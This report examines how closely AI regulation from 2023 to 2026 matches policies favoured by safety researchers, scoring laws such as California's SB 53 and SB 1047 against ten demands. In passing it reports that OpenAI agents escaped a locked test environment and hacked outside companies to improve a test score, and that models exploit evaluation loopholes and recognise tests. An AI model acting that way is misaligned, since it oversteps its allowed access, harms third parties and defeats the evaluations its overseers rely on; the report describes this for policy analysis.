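# How closely AI regulation tracks the policies that safety researchers favour

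## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI regulation means the laws, orders and agreements governments use to try to control how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with everyday uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Since 2023 governments have also begun to write rules for the most capable AI systems, out of concern that one could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or could escape its developer's control. Over the same period safety researchers, who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, have said in surveys, papers and open letters which rules they favour. The question is how closely regulation matches those preferences.

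A close match between AI regulation and the policies safety researchers favour doesn't show that the researchers influenced the law or that the law works. The match may be a coincidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, concludes that the heaviest American state bills failed while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. If companies already publish documents on their safety practices and a legislature then requires them to, the law matches the advice of researchers who had asked for such documents, though they may have had little influence on it. Legislators can also follow the advice closely and still produce a law that prevents nothing, because the tests it relies on are poor or because nobody has the staff to check the results.

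### Match, influence and effect

It helps to keep three claims apart.

- Match: a rule resembles what researchers favour. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who report dangers inside AI companies, and safety researchers commonly regard such protection, according to CSIS, as highly effective and cheap.
- Influence: researchers caused the resemblance. Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to take up the findings of an expert report that California's governor had commissioned, though MultiState, in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, goes only as far as writing that the report "perhaps gave the green light".
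- Effect: the rule lowers risk. The European Union can now demand access to frontier models, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when that power began, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported, so a sound rule may go largely unchecked.

This report examines whether AI regulation matches the policies safety researchers favour, then whether the researchers influenced it, and finally what effect it has. Anyone can establish a match by comparing the law with the advice. Influence is harder to establish because it takes evidence about who drafted, lobbied for and struck out which clause, and the same academics, campaign groups and companies turn up in one jurisdiction after another. CSIS calls the result "coevolution". Effect is harder still, because the disasters that regulation is meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. The *International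 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

None of the three guarantees the next. Researchers can also be wrong, and then a law that departs from their proposals might do more good than one that follows them.

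### Who counts as a safety researcher

A safety researcher is someone who works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, through technical work or governance. Technical work includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluation (testing what it can do) and security (protecting it from theft and sabotage). Governance work includes designing laws, standards and international agreements.

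Safety researchers are a much narrower group than AI researchers as a whole, most of whom work on making systems more capable or on applying them and need no particular expertise in catastrophic risk. A survey of the whole field therefore cannot substitute for a survey of safety researchers. However, safety researchers have a drawback as a source of advice, because people who choose to work on catastrophic risk were probably worried about it to begin with.

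AI ethics scholars, a different group again, study fairness, privacy, accountability and rights, and mostly harms that AI systems already cause. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first global AI safety summit in 2023, governments similarly distinguished risks at the "frontier" of AI, such as misuse and loss of control, from AI's broader impacts on human rights, fairness and privacy. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition covers only the frontier risks and omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Many people work on both kinds of problem, so the distinction applies better to subjects than to people. It also determines what counts as evidence. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026) may be an excellent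 rule, but it is little evidence of whether governments listen to safety researchers.

Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. Some want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in all areas, until someone can show how to build it safely. Others would start by making companies test their models and publish the results. They also disagree about particular draft bills. In October 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer with many safety researchers on its staff, circulated a draft federal bill, which safety advocates criticised as weaker than one already before the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic then promised to revise parts of it. "What safety researchers favour" can therefore only mean what most of them favour, and on some points there may be no majority.

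### The vocabulary of the rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. "General-purpose" means able to handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. "Most capable of its time" is awkward wording for a law because the models it covers keep changing, so legislators usually define frontier models by a number instead.

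The usual number is a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies. SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) as well as the original run. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25, a tenth of that. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second without pause, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and a hundred thousand such chips would need under twelve days.

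Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but it is a crude measure of danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones. The choice of threshold also greatly affects how many models are covered. Using outside estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

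A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make severe harm easier, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network unaided. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Tests can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

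A safety framework is a developer's own document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. American bills often call it a safety and security protocol. It usually centres on an if-then commitment that the company will add certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches a certain level of capability. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a document in 2025, and most practice of this kind is still voluntary. Because the developer sets both the capability level and the response, a law that only requires a framework leaves open how strict the framework has to be.

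In a third-party audit, a body outside the developer either tests a model or checks whether the developer's practices match what it promised in its framework. A company could do well on one and badly on the other. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, argues for using outsiders because companies should not "grade their own homework".

A licence is permission that a company must obtain from a public authority before it trains or releases a model. To get one, the company has to show that its model is acceptable. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. A power to halt instead puts the burden on the government, because the company may go ahead unless an official finds grounds to stop it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would create such a power by letting the commerce secretary suspend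 work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sets out.

### Who can enforce what

The practical difference between a statutory duty to test models and one announced in a press release is who can act when a company ignores it.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and a public authority can pursue those who violate it. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information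 three weeks after these powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In the United States, a federal statute can also displace state law, which is called preemption. If the federal statute is only a "floor", stricter state laws survive.

A code of practice spells out how companies can meet the broad duties in a statute. The EU's code for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must still meet their duties under the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission can punish breaches of the Act but not of the code.

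An executive order is an American president's instruction to federal agencies. It binds officials but affects companies only through powers the agencies already have. The next president can withdraw it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI risks on the first day of his second term, according to the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). Trump's own order of December 2025 cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, maintains that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces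 this position through a year of disputes.

A voluntary pledge relies on its signatories to keep their word. Seven companies made one to the Biden administration in 2023, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day Trump ordered that "Super Intelligence" replace "Artificial Intelligence" as the official term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review their reports. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for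 their controls in place a month later, according to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Pledges can change what companies do. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. The decision was consistent with a promise that leading developers had made in Seoul two years earlier. But as CSIS points out, no authority could have compelled it, and another company might have decided otherwise. David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the 2026 accord was "no substitute for hard law". AI developers are still subject to general law, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already investigating several of them.

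### The main rules and bills, 2023 to December 2026

Many of the American federal dates below come from Broadband Breakfast, most of the European ones from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and much of the rest from CSIS.

- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
- November 2023: Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain.
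- May 2024: Leading developers sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- June 2024: The EU enacts its AI Act.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- January 2025: Trump repeals Executive Order 14110.
- 2 February 2025: The AI Act's first prohibitions take effect.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 2025: The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models appears.
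- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes a framework for a national AI law.
- 14 May 2026: Colorado replaces its AI Act of 2024.
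- By June 2026: Illinois approves its frontier AI bill, S.B. 315.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order on voluntary government access to models before release.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft Great American AI Act.
- 12 June 2026: An export-control directive bars non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
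- 27 July 2026: The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains power to fine developers of general-purpose models.
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to assess AI's risks and opportunities.
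- 16 October 2026: Three US agencies release voluntary practices for handling AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan outlines a FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws standing.
- 2 December 2026: The EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images takes effect.
- 3 December 2026: US officials and the accord's signatories set dates for carrying it out.

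## Writing down what safety researchers favour

Nobody has published an agreed list of the policies that safety researchers favour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the closest thing the field has to a joint statement of its science, endorses no particular policy. A list to compare with regulation therefore has to be compiled from surveys, papers and open letters. Surveys show how many experts support a measure but rarely why, while papers and letters give reasons, but only from people who already agree. The surveys show fairly clear support for milder measures such as risk assessment. The case for licensing, halting development or slowing it down comes almost entirely from papers and letters, and safety researchers disagree about all three.

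### What the surveys found

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts, run in late April and early May 2023, about what "AGI labs should" do. Respondents rated 50 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AGI labs were the companies trying to build it, along with others such as Microsoft and Meta that do similar research. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord and several researchers at Google DeepMind.

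On average, 85.2% of respondents supported each practice, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. The paper highlights five practices that 98% supported, or all but one of the 51 respondents: risk assessment before deployment, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, safety restrictions on their use, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults. Monitoring deployed systems and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it also reached 98%, with slightly lower average ratings. The only practice without majority support was notifying rival labs before deploying a powerful model.

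Some of this agreement probably comes from the wording. Respondents gave an average of 1.8 to the statement that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", and nobody disagreed with it, but restrictions that are appropriate by definition are hard to oppose. Support fell when a statement named a particular restriction. Releasing models in stages scored 1.3. Refusing to open-source a powerful model (letting anyone download and modify it) without evidence that this is safe also scored 1.3, and 13.7% disagreed with it. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout, and defend it as "a feature, not a bug" because the results give later work something to build on. That is reasonable for a first survey, but it is a problem for anyone comparing the results with legislation, because bills consist of details. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes,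 or roughly fifteen seconds a statement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that framing a question differently also substantially changes the answers in expert surveys about AI timelines.

The sample is small, and the authors picked it by hand. They concede that they probably favoured experts they already knew of, but say that 92 people made up a large part of the leading experts in such a small field. About half the respondents worked at AGI labs, and on average they agreed more strongly (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people at think tanks and nonprofits (1.36). But lab employees agreed less strongly than others with two measures that would directly constrain labs. They gave 1.4 to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, against 1.9 from everyone else, and 0.5 to notifying a government before deployment,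 against 1.5 from academics. Neither difference is statistically significant in groups this small.

A low rating is also hard to interpret, because the respondent may think the practice is undesirable or merely impractical. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) avoided this problem by having 29 European experts separately judge the feasibility and desirability of possible developments in AI governance, but its panel was even smaller.

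A 2024 survey used a more demanding question. Its 76 experts, whose fields ranged from AI safety to critical infrastructure, biological and nuclear weapons, and discrimination, judged whether each of 27 measures would reduce particular kinds of risk and whether it was technically feasible. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% thought incident reporting and the sharing of security information effective. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62% to 87% for third-party audits. At least 91% thought each measure feasible. The measures favoured in 2023 therefore still do well when experts judge whether they would work. But for at least one kind of risk, more than a third of the experts did not endorse audits as effective, which is not apparent from the previous year's 98% figure.

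Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, studied how rules might work in practice. A threshold is a point beyond which a developer must do more, such as run extra tests or add safeguards. Between August and October 2024 they ran an expert survey of 98 statements, which drew 166 participants from 379 invitations, and a public consultation with 45 participants. Most invitations went to a network of policy experts attached to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, so the results are weaker evidence of what safety researchers in particular favour. Participants agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56) and that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46). They firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (-1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone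 (-0.42).

The experts' answers varied most on whether some thresholds should be based on training compute, with an average of 0.28, close to neutral. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to select models for further scrutiny (-0.17), while the rest leaned in favour (0.79). Compute is often criticised as a crude measure of danger, and some participants in the consultation also objected that more efficient training methods will make any fixed threshold obsolete. Most experts agreed, however, that compute alone should not determine whether a system is unacceptably dangerous (1.20). Because researchers are so divided, using a compute threshold should not count for or against a law.

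All this fieldwork is now at least two years old, and expert opinion on AI can change quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Newer surveys mostly ask different questions or different people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rank risks. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts. Most of them think AI governance is failing, and their top concerns included regulatory capture, the steering of rules towards the industry's interests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed national security professionals, a majority of whom put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what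 they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

The most relevant recent sample is 59 people who attended an invitation-only meeting on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and they listed advocacy and policy among the fields that most needed extra resources. The organisers did not ask them which rules they wanted. One critic guessed that the invitees represented only about 30% of thinking in the field, and complained that such polls are treated as the opinion of the field's leaders.

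A new survey might well find less agreement than the one from 2023. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends asking American and Chinese experts which risks matter and which remedies are most promising, but predicts contradictory answers and "no clear majority". Nobody has yet run that survey, but the prediction is plausible because the remedies under discussion have become much more drastic than those on the 2023 list.

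### From good practice to legal duty

People can think companies should do something without wanting the law to require it. I might think every company should have outsiders test its software, and still oppose a mandate if I expected it to create a market for cheap, useless tests.

Some safety researchers support a practice but worry that a badly designed mandate for it could do harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for third-party audits but asks what standards auditors should apply, since existing regulation contains few substantive ones. It also warns that shielding companies from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends rewards and protection for whistleblowers but cautions that very generous rewards could give companies a reason to resist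 audits. It suggests that gradual expansion may work better.

The 2023 survey contained no statement about licences, fines or inspections, but a few statements involved governments. Reporting accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors" and other labs scored 1.7, registering large training runs scored 1.1, and notifying a government before deployment scored 0.9, one of the five lowest results. Schuett and colleagues speculate that respondents may have wondered which authority should register training runs, since the statement didn't specify one. Respondents supported nearly every safety practice but were lukewarm about some forms of government oversight.

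The authors describe a route from practice to law in which companies try out safety measures, the good measures become best practice, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt the standards. They hoped their results would help legislators choose what to require. Their survey is therefore a sensible starting point for a list of legal demands, but it doesn't show that 98% of respondents would have voted for a law mandating audits.

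The thresholds survey gives more direct evidence of support for legal duties. Its participants wanted thresholds to be enforceable, and they preferred compliance checks by accredited third parties (1.28) to checks by the companies themselves (0.79). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have taken "enforceable" to describe a well-designed threshold rather than a call for new legal powers. It is fair to infer from all this evidence, though the evidence doesn't directly show, that most safety researchers would support a competently drafted legal duty to carry out the most popular practices.

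### Licensing

The best-known case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a large group from universities, think tanks and AI companies. Their argument starts from three features of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what its model can do. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because users keep finding ways around them. Capabilities also spread through theft, open release or imitation, and regulators cannot recall them once they have spread.

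These features make punishment after the fact a weak tool. A fine does nothing about a model that thousands of people have already copied, and a company may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. The paper therefore proposes that governments first develop safety standards and require developers to register and report, so that officials can see what developers are doing. The two main options it considers for compliance are giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations and requiring a licence before a company may deploy a frontier model, and perhaps before it may train one. It also warns that regulation could entrench large companies or slow useful innovation. The paper's many authors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it, so the length of the author list does not show how many of them favour licensing.

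Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about catastrophic risk, argued against licensing in general in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that as training costs fall, more groups can build a given model, until no authority can police them all, and that people with bad intentions won't apply for a licence. They also argued that licensing would concentrate development in a few companies, so a flaw in one company's model would spread to every product built on it. The objection about falling costs is strong against permanently requiring licences at a fixed level of capability, but weaker against licensing only the most expensive models of the day, which few companies can afford to train. The concern about concentration applies in either case, and some supporters of licensing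 share it.

A power to halt a model is a less drastic alternative. It has some indirect survey support, though the evidence doesn't settle who should give the order to stop. In the thresholds survey, participants agreed that companies should stop developing and deploying a model that crosses a red line, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the company adds (1.27). They were much less sure about using ordinary capability thresholds, which take safeguards into account, to decide whether to pause development (0.50). Five people in the public consultation suggested mandatory outside evaluation through licensing or certification.

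### A pause, a treaty and "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that the statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. People often mention the letter and the statement together, but the statement names no policy, so someone could sign it and still oppose a pause.

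The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further than a six-month pause. Its signatories, again including Hinton and Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, with no set end date, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports doing so.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, set out what enforcing such a prohibition might involve in a 2025 draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would also track any chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Sixteen such chips, each performing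 10^15 operations a second, would take about two years to reach the limit, so anyone trying to exceed it quickly would need a cluster large enough for inspectors to find.

Limiting compute isn't enough on its own, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. This is the most intrusive part of the proposal. MIRI's reasoning is that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one successful violation anywhere could be fatal for everyone. Someone who thinks the problem is difficult but that developers can solve it gradually will find the proposal far too restrictive. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

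Some prominent safety researchers accept much of the diagnosis but don't call for an immediate pause. Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that helped pioneer dangerous-capability evaluations, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce risk further if the world were united behind it. Because it wasn't, he supported having companies commit to stop at specified levels of danger, with regulation to follow. Others think a pause would backfire, for instance by letting less careful developers take the lead. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

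AI ethics scholars objected to the 2023 letters on different grounds. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that Joanna Bryson called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference", and that others noted that some of the main signatories ran AI companies and could simply have paused. These objections concern the signatories' motives, not whether a pause would reduce risk.

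In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies made a more modest request. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called on the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). "Automated" here means that AI systems do the AI research themselves, which the signatories say the leading companies believe could be close. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as being able to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary"; the letter did not ask anyone to stop immediately.

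The letter's request addresses the objection that an international agreement isn't feasible. Governments cannot agree to limits they cannot verify, and people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree to build the means of verification, which may explain the letter's broad support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatories and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

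A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

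Still, 1,324 signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because an open letter records only the people who agreed to sign, and we don't know how many employees read it and declined. A survey with 51 replies from 92 invitations has a known response rate and also records disagreement. Many of the signatories are also not safety researchers. The letter shows that the idea of pacing development has serious support inside the companies, but it doesn't show whether most safety researchers would choose an actual limit.

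### The ten demands

The demands below come from the surveys and the main proposals. Means are on a scale from -2 to 2 and are from the 2023 survey unless marked otherwise in the table. Percentages are the shares of experts in the 2024 survey who judged a measure effective.

| Demand | Survey evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9; 70–86% | Strong support |
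| 2. Tests for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Strong support |
| 3. Third-party audit | 1.8; 62–87% | Strong support |
| 4. Safety restrictions on how models are used | 1.8 in general; 1.2–1.4 for particular forms | Strong support in principle |
| 5. Incident reporting | 1.7; 70–91% | Strong support |
| 6. Security of model weights | 1.3–1.6 for related practices | Clear support |
| 7. Whistleblower protection | Not on the 2023 list | Support from reports and letters |
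| 8. Coverage of internal use before release | 1.0 | Moderate support |
| 9. Public power to license or halt a model | No licensing statement; 1.27 for companies pausing at red lines (thresholds survey) | Contested |
| 10. Agreed limits on the pace or kind of development | 1.2 for gradual scaling; 0.6 for avoiding jumps in capability | Contested |

Red teaming has no row of its own because laws can treat it as part of capability testing or auditing. Model weights, in the sixth row, are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The 2023 survey had no single statement about securing the weights, so the range covers its statements on protection against espionage (1.6), security that would eventually match an intelligence agency's (1.4) and a system for tracking every copy (1.3).

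Whistleblower protection appeared in the 2023 survey only as a respondent's suggestion, but the case for it has grown since. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a frontier developer, so employees may be the first to learn of a danger. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies joined AI researchers in an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report commissioned by California's governor, cites the letter and notes that many existing protections focus on violations of the law. Few laws are specific to AI, so an employee could discover something very dangerous but legal and might not be protected for reporting it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* proposes closing part of this gap by prohibiting retaliation, as American financial law already does.

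In 2023, respondents gave only moderate support to the idea that labs should treat a model used internally, such as one that writes code for their own staff, like one they release to customers. The OpenAI incident of 2026 makes this demand look much more important, because the agents did their damage during a test, and a rule that applied only once a model reached customers would have come too late.

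The list reflects judgements that someone else could reasonably have made differently. Know-your-customer checks, which verify who is using a powerful model, averaged 1.4 in the 2023 survey and no respondent disagreed with them, but they appear here only as one possible restriction on use. Internal use has its own row despite a lower average. The ninth and tenth demands are on the list because leaving them out would hide the largest disagreements among safety researchers. Including them also lowers the marks of any law that does not meet them.

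### How the score works

For each demand, a law scores 0 if it does not address the demand, 1 if it only requires developers to disclose what they do about it, and 2 if it sets a requirement that developers must meet and an outside body can enforce. The maximum total is 20.

Suppose a legislature requires every company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model to publish a safety framework. The document must explain how the company assesses risk before deployment, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, whether it uses outside auditors and how it protects its model weights. The attorney general can fine a company that fails to publish. This law scores 1 on each of the first, second, third and sixth demands and 0 on the other six, for a total of 4 out of 20.

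The fine doesn't justify a 2 because it only enforces publication. A company could announce that it uses no outside auditors and still comply. If the legislature also required companies to commission an audit before deployment, and fined those that didn't, the mark for third-party audit would rise to 2 and the total to 5. If it then let employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers, the mark for whistleblower protection would rise from 0 to 2 and the total to 7.

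A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks is harder to score. It has more force than a bare duty to publish, because it holds companies to what they promise. It still gets a 1, because the company writes its own framework and a 2 requires a minimum set by someone outside the company.

The score also ignores the quality of what companies disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such documents criterion by criterion. It gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 75% for its speak-up culture because its framework clearly promised to protect whistleblowers, even though it offered few details. A law that required only the publication of such promises would score 1 however detailed they were. The score measures how closely a law matches a policy, not the law's effect, so a 2 does not mean that an authority has the staff or the will to use its powers.

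Finally, the total gives every demand equal weight, so two points for incident reporting count as much as two for a power to halt a dangerous model. Few safety researchers would value them equally, but the surveys provide no basis for choosing better weights. A law's total is therefore best read alongside the demands it meets. Anyone who rejects the two contested demands can drop them and score out of 16. The invented law, as first written, would still get 4.

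## Checking the American state laws

Three American states now have laws written specifically for frontier developers. California enacted the first, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois borrowed most of its wording. On the ten demands, SB 53 scores 10 out of 20, New York's RAISE Act scores 8, and Illinois's SB 315 scores 11. All three laws require companies to report serious incidents, and two of them protect whistleblowers. On most of the other demands, they only require companies to explain what they do, and none lets officials stop a model.

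California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, a bill much closer to what safety researchers favour. It would have scored at least 16, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, plus some expensive fine-tuned versions of them.

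Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down completely. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", and keep records that let others repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

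The most important clause would have banned a developer from releasing a model, or using it internally, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The company would have made that judgement first, but the Attorney General could have challenged it in court. The bill set no numerical limit on risk. For the related duty to take reasonable care, courts would have had to consider how good the company's protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models. A company could therefore have been held liable for being less careful than its rivals, and the standard would have risen as the industry improved. Companies would also have been unsure exactly what the law required until courts had decided some cases.

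From 2026, developers would have needed an independent audit every year. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's work.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that would have been $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a company to stop violating the law.

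Legislators had already softened the bill by then. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. The final bill would instead have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the compute thresholds, with no power to license models. Amendments in August 2024 also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, which is easier to meet.

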